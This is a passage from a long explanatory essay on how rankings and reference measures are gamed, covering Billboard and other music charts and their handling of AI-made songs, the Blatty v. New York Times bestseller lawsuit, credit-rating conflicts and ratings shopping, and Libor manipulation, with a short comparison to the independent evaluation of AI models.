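The music magazine Billboard publishes the best-known charts of songs and albums in the United States and decides what they count. It has changed the rules often, mostly for sensible reasons. Each change moved some records up and others down, even when people were listening to the same music. The New York Times has similar freedom over its list of bestselling books. An author who believed the paper had wrongly left his novel off the list sued, and lost in 1986.

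### From shop employees to barcodes

Until May 1991, Billboard based its album chart on record shop employees' reports of what was selling. From its 25 May issue, the magazine used figures from SoundScan, a company that collected sales data from barcode scanners at shop tills. Hard rock, metal, alternative rock, R&B, rap and country turned out to be more popular than people in the business had thought, according to The Ringer (2021).

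In June the rap group N.W.A, whose music was too violent for radio, had the number one album. It had entered the chart a week earlier at number two, the highest debut in four years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pop Album Chart* (1991) reported. Albums by Metallica and the country singer Garth Brooks later debuted at number one. The Triplets, a pop act, had a single that reached 14th on the Hot 100, Billboard's main song chart, but their album dropped off the first SoundScan chart, according to Radio X (2021).

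The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported complaints from some record executives that SoundScan's sample of shops was inadequate and favoured established acts over newcomers. The Triplets' disappearance fits that complaint, but it fits equally well with shop employees having overstated the album's sales. The rise of country and rap is better evidence for the new method, because it seems more likely that shop employees had overlooked those sales than that the scanners had recorded sales that didn't happen.

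Scanning didn't end tampering. In February 1993 SoundScan acknowledged for the first time that it had caught someone trying to manipulate the charts. A small shop in Raleigh, North Carolina, had falsified its sales figures for four R&B singles. For one of them, SWV's "I'm So Into You", it reported 20 times the sales of huge chain stores in New York or Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). SoundScan was looking for deviations of this kind, but it might have missed a shop that only doubled its figures.

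### What counts as a sale

The data company Luminate now does SoundScan's job. Billboard's album chart adds up sales and streams in "album units", and since January 2026 one unit has been one album sold, ten songs sold, 1,000 streams by paying subscribers or 2,500 free streams with advertising. A unit previously took 1,250 paid or 3,750 free streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *On-demand streams to count more under Billboard's new method*. With invented figures for two albums, the change reverses their order:

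| | Album A | Album B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies sold | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Paid streams | 10 million | 0 |
| Free streams | 0 | 105 million |
| Units under the old weights | 38,000 | 33,000 |
| Units under the new weights | 40,000 | 47,000 |

The Hot 100 also includes radio airplay. Billboard weights its all-format radio figures by estimated audience size, so a play at four in the afternoon counts for more than one at four in the morning.

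The Express Tribune reports that YouTube, where many people listen for free, withdrew its data from Billboard's charts in January after objecting that paid streams would still count for more than free ones. Luminate still receives YouTube's figures, but Billboard's charts have left them out for all of 2026 and will include them again from 1 January 2027, according to Luminate's *Methodology FAQs*. A song with a large YouTube audience could therefore rise in the new year without gaining listeners. YouTube, an interested party, changed the measure by withholding data, without altering any figure or persuading Billboard to change its rules.

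Record companies look for cheap ways to add sales, and Billboard responds by disallowing them. Sellers used to offer a download with a physical record, and the download could count at once even if the record shipped weeks later. In July 2020 Billboard announced that it would stop letting sellers report these bundles as digital sales, according to the fan page *BILLBOARD HOT 100*. The current rules go further by making any promotional tactic they don't mention ineligible, as Luminate's *About the Charts* explains. This is harder to get around than a list of forbidden tricks, because a record company gains nothing by inventing a new trick.

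However, the detailed rules on bundles are behind a login. Someone without an account has to ask for access, and Luminate may refer the request to Billboard. Luminate also limits how often one listener's streams of a song can count, but its public explanation of the limit for YouTube doesn't give the number. Keeping the number private makes it harder for fans to organise streaming right up to the limit. Hiding the rules on bundles is harder to justify, because anyone betting on a chart position needs to know which sales will count.

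Billboard can also remove a song when nobody disputes its numbers. Under its older rules, a falling song left the Hot 100 after 20 weeks if it ranked below 50th, or after 52 weeks if it ranked below 25th. Teddy Swims' "Lose Control" stayed for more than two years, until Billboard tightened these rules in October 2025, according to Michigan Public's *After months of the same songs on the Hot 100* (2025). A forecaster could have predicted the song's audience correctly that autumn and still been wrong about its chart position.

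### Which chart an AI song topped

In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by the AI-created act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart, which ranks songs by paid downloads. Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) reports estimated sales of around 3,000. *AI-Made 'Walk My Walk' Holds No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Sales*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports roughly 2,500, based on Luminate's data.

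On the album chart's scale, 3,000 downloads count for as much as 300,000 paid streams. At an assumed price of $1 per download, someone could have bought the top position for about $3,000. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but at that price even a modest bet on this chart would make manipulation worthwhile.

The headline on FOX 2 Detroit's *Walk My Walk* (2025) accurately called the song the most-downloaded country song in the US, but a reader who didn't know how few people still buy downloads would have thought it was a much bigger hit. Particle.news adds that the act's profiles didn't disclose any use of AI and that AI's exact role remained uncertain, so a bet on an "AI-generated" number one would also have needed a rule for proving how the song was made.

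The same month, "I Run" by HAVEN entered the UK singles chart at number 56 and reached number 9 in the midweek update, according to Official Charts' *I RUN*. It never appeared in the full chart again, because the chart's compiler suspended it after streaming services received takedown notices. The Music quotes the compiler's policy of excluding any recording it believes may infringe someone's rights. People on TikTok were claiming the song was AI-generated, but the compiler could exclude it without deciding whether they were right.

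"Jag vet, du är inte min", credited to a singer called Jacub, reached number one on Spotify's Swedish chart, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden's Official Charts*. In January 2026 IFPI Sweden, the record industry trade body that compiles the official chart, Sverigetopplistan, barred the song from it because the song was mainly AI-generated. A journalist had traced the song to people connected with a Danish music company. The producers replied that they had not just "pressed a button" and that AI was a tool in a process guided by humans, according to TechRepublic's *Bandcamp and Sweden Hit Back Against AI-Generated Music*.

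IFPI Sweden applied an eligibility rule and did not change the count. Chart compilers used such rules before AI too. In 2019, Billboard removed Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" from its country chart, an episode the Miami Herald discusses.

| Song | Chart | Highest position |
|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk" | Billboard Country Digital Song Sales | 1 |
| "Jag vet, du är inte min" | Spotify's Swedish chart | 1 |
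| "Jag vet, du är inte min" | Sverigetopplistan | Excluded |
| "I Run" | UK midweek update | 9 |
| "I Run" | UK singles chart | 56, then suspended |

A bet that one of these songs would reach the top ten would have paid out on three of the five charts.

### Record companies and the rules on AI

On 29 July 2026 a group of record companies, including Sony, Universal and Warner, proposed common rules for AI recordings on official charts. The group also includes independent companies (Houghton 2026, *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*). Their international trade body, IFPI (2026), announced the next day that it was applying the rules to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It is also working with its national groups to extend the rules to more than 20 other charts. Its list does not include Billboard's charts or the main British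 chart.

The principles require a recording to be "substantially human made", to raise no concerns about manipulation, and to come from an AI service that is "properly authorised and lawful". A compiler must exclude a recording if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of these criteria, which is a low standard of proof. The companies also back a labelling scheme that separates "AI-Generated" from "AI-Assisted" tracks, and the "AI-Generated" label automatically disqualifies a track. The scheme is voluntary, and anyone hoping for a chart position has a reason to choose "AI-Assisted".

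The record companies are interested parties because their artists compete with AI songs for chart places. They also license music to AI services, so a company that refuses a licence may be able to keep a service's songs off the charts. The companies have a serious complaint, since developers trained many AI music tools on artists' recordings without permission, and IFPI is open about representing the industry. But anyone using its charts to measure the popularity of AI music would underestimate it, however accurately the compilers counted streams.

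ARIA (2026), the Australian industry association, has applied similar rules since its chart of 31 August. Its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said the charts would remain "a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes" and that rewarding unlicensed AI output would undercut the music ARIA exists to represent. Those aims conflict when Australians play a lot of AI music.

ARIA can remove a recording retrospectively, adjust past chart positions and ask for the return of a number one award. The terms of a bet on the Australian number one therefore have to specify whether the chart as first published is final. A snapshot would preserve the original ranking but wouldn't settle whether a later correction should override it. ARIA, unlike Billboard, publishes its chart code, and artists and their representatives can contest an exclusion. The announcement doesn't mention a similar right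 for people who have bet on the result.

### The novel missing from the bestseller list

The New York Times compiles its bestseller list from sales reports by a sample of shops that it doesn't name, and its editors decide whether to count bulk orders. Defenders of this secrecy usually say that it stops authors from buying their way onto the list. Suppose that 2,000 of a country's 20,000 bookshops report to the paper, and an author orders 5,000 copies of their own book. If the author knows which shops report, all 5,000 sales can reach the paper. If the author has to spread the orders at random across all the shops, only about 500 do, so secrecy makes buying a place on the list ten times as expensive. Secrecy also makes it hard for an author whose book is missing from the list to find out why.

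William Peter Blatty, who wrote *The Exorcist*, sued the New York Times when his later novel *Legion* didn't appear on its bestseller list. According to the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Blatty v. New York Times Co* (1986), he alleged that *Legion* had sold enough copies to qualify and that the paper had refused to look at figures his publisher offered. He also claimed that the forms the Times sent to bookshops came with 36 titles already printed on them, which encouraged shops to report those books and discouraged them from reporting others. If that was true, a book missing from the form had to outsell the printed titles to look equally popular.

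Without hearing evidence on these claims, the court concluded that Blatty could not win even if the facts he alleged were true. He had sued on several grounds, including interference with his business prospects, negligence and false advertising, but the court found that they all made the same complaint, that the Times had published a damaging falsehood. The constitutional protection of free speech limits such claims whatever the plaintiff calls them. One limit is that the false statement must be "of and concerning" the plaintiff, meaning that it refers to them by name or clear implication.

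The list didn't name Blatty or *Legion*, and that omission was his whole complaint. It also didn't refer to him by implication, because a statement about a large group doesn't identify any one member, and courts had generally treated groups of more than about 25 as too large. Blatty's own argument about the forms weakened his case, since it implied that more than 36 books were competing for the 15 places on the list.

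In a footnote, the court added that Blatty had not shown a falsehood either. In a note beneath the list, the Times said only that it used computer-processed figures from about 2,000 bookshops. The court took this to describe a general ranking from a sample, not a promise of an accurate count of all sales. This modest description of the method helped protect the Times, even though most readers probably took the list for a record of what sold best.

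Three of the seven judges thought the majority's rule was too broad. Justice Grodin imagined that the Times found Blatty's novel to be the top seller in its own survey and deliberately replaced it with a book the Times had published. Under the majority's rule, Blatty would still have no claim for interference, because nothing in the false list would refer to him. Grodin would have allowed that claim. He agreed that Blatty's actual claim should fail, because Blatty had alleged at most that the paper was careless.

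The court didn't decide whether the Times owed authors a duty of care, because it rejected the claim on free speech grounds. But somebody who had bet on *Legion* reaching the list would have had an even weaker case than Blatty. The list didn't refer to the bettor either, and the bettor's only connection with the Times would have been a bet the paper knew nothing about. A publisher usually owes nothing to strangers who bet on its rankings, unless it has agreed to do so. The institute whose war map Polymarket used had made no such agreement and objected to the bets. If a careless ranking harms those strangers, the list owner's legal penalty (F in the manipulation condition) is therefore close to zero, and they have to rely on the owner's concern for its reputation.

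## Credit ratings in regulation and contracts

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Regulators and lenders have written ratings into capital rules, investment mandates and contracts, so a new rating from Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) or Fitch, the three largest agencies, can oblige a company to hand over billions of dollars within days. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, AAA is the safest rating, followed by AA, A, BBB, BB and so on. Plus and minus signs divide most of these ratings into notches. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade" and the rest are "junk".

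### How an opinion became a trigger

Rules have often tied the amount of capital that banks and insurers need to the ratings of the bonds they hold. Capital is money from their owners that can absorb losses. Suppose a rule requires $2 of capital per $100 of AAA bonds and $8 per $100 of BBB bonds (invented figures). A bank with $1 billion of bonds would need $20 million of capital if they were all rated AAA and $80 million if they were all rated BBB. An upgrade from BBB to AAA would free $60 million, even if the borrowers were no safer.

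*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) describes several other uses. Many pension and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, so a downgrade to BB+ can force them to sell. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) designates the agencies whose ratings count for regulatory purposes. Private firms also set rules based on ratings. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers' bond index used the lower of Moody's and S&P's ratings to separate investment grade from junk. It then switched to the middle of the ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The switch moved a bond with BB+ from S&P and the equivalent of BBB− from the other two from junk to investment grade, although none of its ratings had changed.

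A rating clause in a contract can require a company to post more collateral if its own credit rating falls. The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold credit default swaps, which insured buyers against default on mortgage-linked securities. When those securities lost value, AIG had to post collateral, meaning cash or assets that the buyer holds as protection. But many contracts let AIG leave the first part of a loss uncovered while its rating stayed high. On $17.09 billion of swaps with Goldman Sachs, AIG owed no collateral until the loss passed 4%, provided that its rating was in the AA category. If AIG lost that rating, it could lose this allowance, which was worth up to about $680 million.

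ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) reproduces AIG's August 2008 estimate of what a downgrade would let its trading partners demand:

| | On a fall to A1 (Moody's) and A+ (S&P) | In addition, on a fall to A2 and A |
|---|---|---|
| Extra collateral | $13.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Payments if contracts ended early | $4.6 billion | $0.8 billion |

On 15 September Moody's cut AIG from Aa3 to A2 and S&P cut it from AA− to A−, so both sets of clauses applied at once. ProPublica puts the extra collateral that AIG had to raise at $14.5 billion, which matches the August estimate. On the mortgage-linked swaps alone, actual collateral demands rose by $8.6 billion between 12 and 15 September, to $32.0 billion, of which AIG had posted $19.6 billion. On 16 September the Federal Reserve pledged a rescue loan of $85 billion.

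AIG might have collapsed without any rating clauses. Firms that had borrowed securities from AIG were also returning them and taking back their cash, $5.2 billion on 15 September alone. But the clauses brought a large part of the claims forward to the day when AIG was least able to pay. They also made the rating partly circular, because S&P gave AIG's reduced ability to meet further collateral demands as one reason for the downgrade, and the downgrade increased those demands. An agency that knows this has a reason to delay a downgrade it believes is justified, even if nobody is paying it to be lenient.

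### Who pays and who chooses

Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, who could pass them on. Becker and Milbourn cite the view that the spread of cheap photocopying helped end this arrangement in the early 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Under this *issuer-pays* model, investors read ratings for free and the rated company is the customer. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value for most ratings, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could bring in $212,500.

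An issuer can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary view and publishing only the most favourable. This is hard with ordinary company bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all those sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, and can work from published accounts. It is much easier with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans and bonds and divide the income into slices called tranches. The senior tranche is the safest because it gets paid first. An agency can't rate a CDO if the issuer withholds the details. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that the banks assembling CDOs had free access to the agencies' software, and could drop an agency for a small fee if the two disagreed.

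Shopping inflates ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves BB+, one notch below investment grade. Each of three agencies is equally likely to rate it one notch too low, correctly or one notch too high, independently of the others. The result then depends on which rating counts:

| Rating that counts | Average error | Chance of passing as investment grade |
|---|---|---|
| One agency, chosen in advance | 0 | 33% |
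| Lower of two | −0.44 notches | 11% |
| Middle of three | 0 | 26% |
| Best of three | +0.67 notches | 70% |

With three agencies, there are 27 equally likely combinations of ratings. In eight of them no agency rates the bond too high, so the best of the three ratings is investment grade in the other 19. The bond's chance of passing is more than double what it would be with one agency, even though no agency has biased its rating. Using the middle rating avoids this bias only if the issuer can't hide any of the three.

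*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found signs of ratings shopping in CDOs backed by other securities. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. One would expect this if some issuers had stopped at the first agency to give a good rating, but the single-rated tranches may also have differed in ways the data don't capture.

### Evidence that payment changes ratings

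S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 is an unusually clean test of whether issuer payment raises ratings, because Moody's was already charging issuers and rated many of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of company bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before it began charging issuers in July 1974, then rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a category. This rise lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the average issuer at the time roughly $51,000 a year.

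The comparison rules out a general improvement in bonds, which would have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P also raised its ratings only on bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had stronger reasons to seek a better rating. But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. Issuers may share private information with an agency they pay, and S&P may have been too cautious without it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this reading. It found that agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid agencies, after they adopted issuer-pays. Better information could have raised some ratings, and the wish to please customers could have raised others.

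Having investors pay for ratings again would also leave raters with a conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that raters favour their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors.

The evidence on CDOs is much harder to explain innocently. Griffin and Tang obtained data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, and compared the share of each that one large agency rated AAA with the share its model implied. The agency exceeded its model in 84% of cases, and the AAA share was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied. The agency added the most where the model implied the smallest AAA shares. In the lowest fifth, the model implied 42.6% and the agency gave 69.4%, which for a $500 million CDO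 meant that $134 million of debt was rated AAA by judgement alone. In the highest fifth, where the model implied 85.3%, the agency added almost nothing.

An analyst's judgement can improve on a model, for example when the analyst knows that a manager is skilled or that a deal has extra insurance. Griffin and Tang checked for such reasons and found that they did not explain the additions to the AAA tranches. CDOs with larger additions also suffered more downgrades up to July 2009, whereas good judgement should have produced AAA tranches that held up equally well with or without an addition. The agency had also applied a looser default standard than the one it stated for AAA, and over 90% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only the AA standard. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the additions and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would on average have received BBB, and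 that the difference was worth about $86 billion across the sample.

None of this proves that analysts knowingly sold ratings. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that the company had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang themselves note that the SEC's search of more than two million emails produced only a few embarrassing ones. An agency could get the same results if its staff kept finding reasons to agree with customers and nobody rewarded them for disagreeing.

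### Reputation and competition

Like Arena, which also sells to companies it ranks, the agencies argue that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped trusting them. An analyst reported in 2007 that S&P considered reputation more important than revenue, and the head of Moody's made a similar statement. Before the crisis, the evidence for this defence was fairly good. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002. The defence still has some support for company bonds, where Jiang and colleagues found only a small bias.

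Reputation disciplines rating agencies slowly. An agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures, and a single default doesn't show that the rating was wrong, while lenient ratings bring in profits at once. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, and the industry's growth was concentrated in structured products such as CDOs. When those products failed, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz, more than 11,000 of the downgrades affected securities rated AAA. Moody's, S&P and Fitch are still the three major agencies. Investors could hardly leave them while regulations and contracts required ratings. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues on theoretical grounds that reputation can keep ratings sound, and that regulators' reliance on ratings probably did more damage than the choice of who pays for them.

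Many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the following years, while in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. If competition improved ratings, those from Moody's and S&P should have become more accurate where Fitch gained most.

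Ratings became more generous as Fitch's market share rose. A rise of 14 percentage points went with an average increase of 0.19 notches, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a notch. Ratings also became less useful for predicting default. In one version of the test, companies rated junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency facing more competition expects to earn less in future from a good reputation, so it has less reason to protect it.

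Fitch may also have grown in industries that were changing in other ways. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and borrowing or profits, but Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. A study cited by Becker and Milbourn found that insurers' ratings improved when a second agency arrived. These results give little reason to expect competition to fix ratings, and only moderate evidence that it makes them worse.

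### What the reforms changed

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, which reduces what an issuer or investor gains from an inflated rating (G in the manipulation condition). Federal regulators largely did so. Under the rules on which bonds a national bank may buy, a bond became "investment grade" if the bank itself judged the borrower able to pay. The bank no longer has to rely on an agency paid by the seller, but it may also want the bond to qualify. Section 939A did not change private contracts or the rules that US states set for insurers.

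Congress considered taking away the issuer's choice of agency. In May 2010 the Senate approved Al Franken's proposal for a board that would assign agencies to structured products. In the example above, assignment would cut the BB+ bond's chance of passing from 70% to 33%. The final act ordered a study instead, which SEC staff published in December 2012, and the SEC never set up the board. A reasonable objection to the board was that agencies have less reason to be accurate when their work is assigned to them. The board would have needed to track defaults and give poor raters less work.

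In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. In January 2017 Moody's settled similar claims for almost $864 million, about 38% of its 2007 revenue. Neither settlement ended the issuer-pays model. The federal case against S&P relied on the company's public statements that its ratings were objective and independent. The New York Times had been safer in the *Blatty* case partly because it had promised so little about its bestseller list. The settlements were large enough to matter, but for an analyst rating a CDO in 2006, they were nine or eleven years away.

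European rules went further on paper. The EU has registered and supervised agencies since the crisis, and a 2013 regulation lets investors sue an agency for intentional or grossly negligent breaches of the rules. It also requires two ratings for each structured product and, for products built from other securitised debt, makes issuers change agencies every four years. Requiring two ratings reduces ratings shopping but does not end it. If the issuer in the example publishes the best two of its three ratings, their average is still a third of a notch too high. There is some evidence that supervision helps. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

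### Private ratings at American insurers

State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Since 2004, an insurer hasn't had to submit a bond to the NAIC's own analysts if a recognised agency has rated it. The NAIC converts the rating directly into the category that determines how much capital the insurer needs. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), published by the securitisation industry's trade body, SFA, reports that about 80% of US insurers' fixed-income securities get their category this way.

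A growing share of these ratings are private letters that only the issuer and a few investors can read. Insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds rose from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025. The three major agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller firms rose from roughly 2,000 to 7,000, according to Institutional Investor. Outsiders can't compare a private rating with the bond's price or another agency's opinion, so concern for reputation restrains the agencies even less.

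The NAIC studied 109 securities that its analysts had assessed and that later received private ratings. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, 3.01 at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. The NAIC withdrew the study in May 2025 after the industry objected. The sample probably exaggerates the general gap, because insurers that disliked the NAIC's assessment had more reason to seek another, but this also makes it good evidence that insurers could get a higher rating when they sought one.

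In June 2026 researchers at Columbia Business School published a much larger study, covering more than $4 trillion of insurers' assets. They estimated that life insurers might need $45 billion more capital if private ratings were as strict as public ones. KBRA, which issues private ratings and so has an interest in the dispute, replied that the figure was a modelled sensitivity and "not an observed shortfall". According to Private Equity Wire, KBRA's main objection was that the study applied a two-notch downgrade to every privately rated security, although its strongest evidence came from junk debt, a small part of the market. This is a fair criticism of the $45 billion estimate, but it doesn't weaken the evidence on junk debt.

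Insurance regulators can now override a rating. The NAIC adopted this power in August 2024 and planned to start using it in January 2026. The start was delayed, but the power was operational by August 2026, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026). *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes the process. NAIC analysts flag a rating that looks unreasonable, and insurers holding the security have 45 days to supply information, which may be extended by another 45. The analysts then make their own assessment and can ask for the rating's removal only if it differs from their assessment by at least three notches. A group of state regulators takes the final vote after hearing from the insurer and, if the insurer wishes, the rating agency.

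The three-notch test protects insurers from losing a rating over an ordinary difference of opinion, but it also leaves most moderate inflation untouched. Ratings that were uniformly two notches too high, as KBRA says the Columbia estimate assumes, would never meet the test, and neither would the average gap in the NAIC's own withdrawn study. If regulators remove a rating and another recognised agency has rated the same security, the insurer may use that rating instead, so an insurer that has sought favourable ratings from two agencies may lose little. The NAIC describes its aim as moving from "blind reliance" to "informed reliance", but so far its only standard for accepting an agency is the SEC's designation. In August it sent a draft framework for assessing agencies back for revision.

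In September 2026, federal prosecutors were investigating insurers that had disclosed more than $20 billion of loans without the required "affiliated" label. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that when Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether state oversight was adequate, the NAIC cited its override power, which lets it challenge private ratings, as one of its improvements. That power can address lenient ratings but not missing labels. Marc Rowan, who runs the investment firm Apollo, warned about insurers shopping for lenient regulation as states loosen their rules to attract them.

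### How far the comparison with AI evaluation goes

If an AI company pays three outside evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report, the published result will be too favourable even if all three are honest. The same happens when a bond issuer publishes only the best of several ratings. Evaluating AI is also more like rating CDOs than rating company bonds, because outsiders can't fully assess an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring, for instance, depended on examples that the public never saw.

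The comparison between credit ratings and AI risk estimates fails because errors in ratings can show up much sooner. Suppose an agency says that each of 1,000 unrelated bonds has a 0.1% chance of defaulting within a year, but the true chance is 1%. The agency would expect one default, and about ten would occur. If its figure were right, the chance of ten or more defaults would be less than one in a million, so one year is enough to expose the error. Now suppose an evaluator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year, but the true chance is again 1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99% if the evaluator were right and is about 90% at the true rate. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which figure was correct, and the error might become clear only after a catastrophe.

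AAA tranches of CDOs seldom failed in good years and then many failed together, so a long clean record was weak evidence of safety. Researchers could still look back at hundreds of CDOs and find where the rating agency had departed from its model. An AI evaluator's narrower findings can be checked in a similar way. For example, someone may later show that a model can carry out an attack that the evaluator reported it couldn't. But a record of being right about such findings is weaker evidence that the evaluator is right about catastrophe.

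Two evaluators could also assess the same model on the same scale, as Moody's and S&P did with bonds. Comparing their ratings would reveal a lenient evaluator before anything went wrong, but only while the evaluators' incentives differ. Jiang and colleagues could detect the effect of payment because for a few years issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. After July 1974, when issuers were paying both agencies, their ratings agreed.

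## Libor and the rules for financial reference rates

Each working day, large banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. An average of their estimates, the London Interbank Offered Rate (Libor), set the interest on loans, mortgages and derivatives around the world. The same banks held contracts whose value depended on that average. The last panel of banks, which set the dollar rate, closed in 2023.

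### How the rate was made

HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the discussion paper of an inquiry led by the regulator Martin Wheatley, puts the contracts tied to Libor at $300 trillion or more. Other estimates went as high as $800 trillion. These are notional amounts, which the parties use to calculate interest, so most of the money never changed hands. But a change of one basis point (0.01 percentage points) on $300 trillion alters interest payments by $30 billion a year, before allowing for contracts that cancel each other out.

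For each currency and loan length, every bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable amount from other banks just before 11 am. Ten currencies and 15 loan lengths produced 150 rates a day. The banks had made few real loans in many of these categories, and the rules didn't require them to base their estimates on real loans. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the banks' own trade body, ran the process.

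Until February 2011 the dollar panel had 16 members. The data company Thomson Reuters dropped the highest four answers and the lowest four, and averaged the other eight. Suppose the 16 banks honestly submit 5.01%, 5.02% and so on up to 5.16%, and then the bank at 5.16% submits 4.90% instead:

| | Lowest four (dropped) | Middle eight (averaged) | Highest four (dropped) | Libor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
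| All honest | 5.01 to 5.04 | 5.05 to 5.12 | 5.13 to 5.16 | 5.085% |
| One false figure | 4.90, 5.01 to 5.03 | 5.04 to 5.11 | 5.12 to 5.15 | 5.075% |

Thomson Reuters would discard the false figure, but Libor would still fall by a basis point, because 5.04 moves into the middle group and 5.12 moves out. A submission of 1% would have the same effect, so trimming limits how far one bank can move the rate. It works less well against several banks acting together.

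### Submissions that suited the traders

The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the UK regulator fined Barclays, shows how routine the manipulation was. Barclays' derivatives traders asked the colleagues who made its Libor submissions for high or low figures, sometimes almost daily. On Friday 10 March 2006, one trader wanted a very low three-month dollar rate for Monday, when about $80 billion of the desk's contracts would reset. He hoped Barclays would be "kicked out" of the average. That Monday, the submitter told another trader that he was submitting 4.90% although he should have been submitting 4.91%.

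If all $80 billion was positioned to gain from a lower Libor, a one-basis-point fall was worth $2 million over three months. Changing one bank's submission by one basis point moves the average by at most an eighth of that, so the favour could have been worth up to $250,000. Asking for it took only an email, so C in the manipulation condition was close to zero. Until December 2009, Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions that might have raised q.

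Traders could move the rate further by recruiting other banks. A Barclays trader spent two months arranging a low rate for Euribor, Libor's euro equivalent, on 19 March 2007, when many futures contracts settled. Afterwards he told a trader at another bank that "the trick is you must not do this alone".

### Submissions that made a bank look healthy

During the financial crisis, Barclays' managers interfered for a different reason. Each bank's submissions were public, and a high one suggested that other banks were nervous about lending to it. In a September 2007 article, Bloomberg asked what was happening at Barclays to make its rivals charge it so much for loans. On 29 November, a Barclays submitter saw one-month dollar loans offered at 5.60% and planned to submit 5.50%. His managers expected bad publicity, so they overruled him and Barclays submitted 5.30%.

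A trader might want Libor higher or lower depending on the day, but fear of publicity pushed many banks' submissions down at once. If all 16 banks in the example cut their figures by 10 basis points, Libor falls by 10 basis points despite the trimming. Barclays believed that other banks were understating their costs by more than it was. Its three-month dollar figure was among the highest four, or tied with one of them, on 89% of days between September 2007 and December 2008. Thomson Reuters would have excluded its figure on most of those days, so Barclays' cuts probably lowered Libor less than the low figures from the rest of the panel did.

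Nobody could say precisely how wrong the published rate was, because lending between banks for longer than overnight had almost stopped.

### Proof and fines

In April 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported doubts about the banks' submissions. The BBA reviewed the process that summer and kept it. Barclays had told regulators that other banks' figures looked too low, but had said much less about its own.

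Investigators found the best evidence in emails, instant messages and recorded calls. The Financial Services Authority counted at least 173 requests to Barclays' submitters about dollar Libor. It compared 111 of them with what the bank submitted and found that around 70% of the submissions fitted the request, 14% did not and the rest were unclear. Some would have fitted by chance, so the submitters' replies are stronger evidence than the percentage. In December 2006, one submitter agreed to a request and set himself a calendar reminder reading "USD 3mth LIBOR DOWN". On the day of the reminder, Barclays' submission fell by half a basis point, then went back up.

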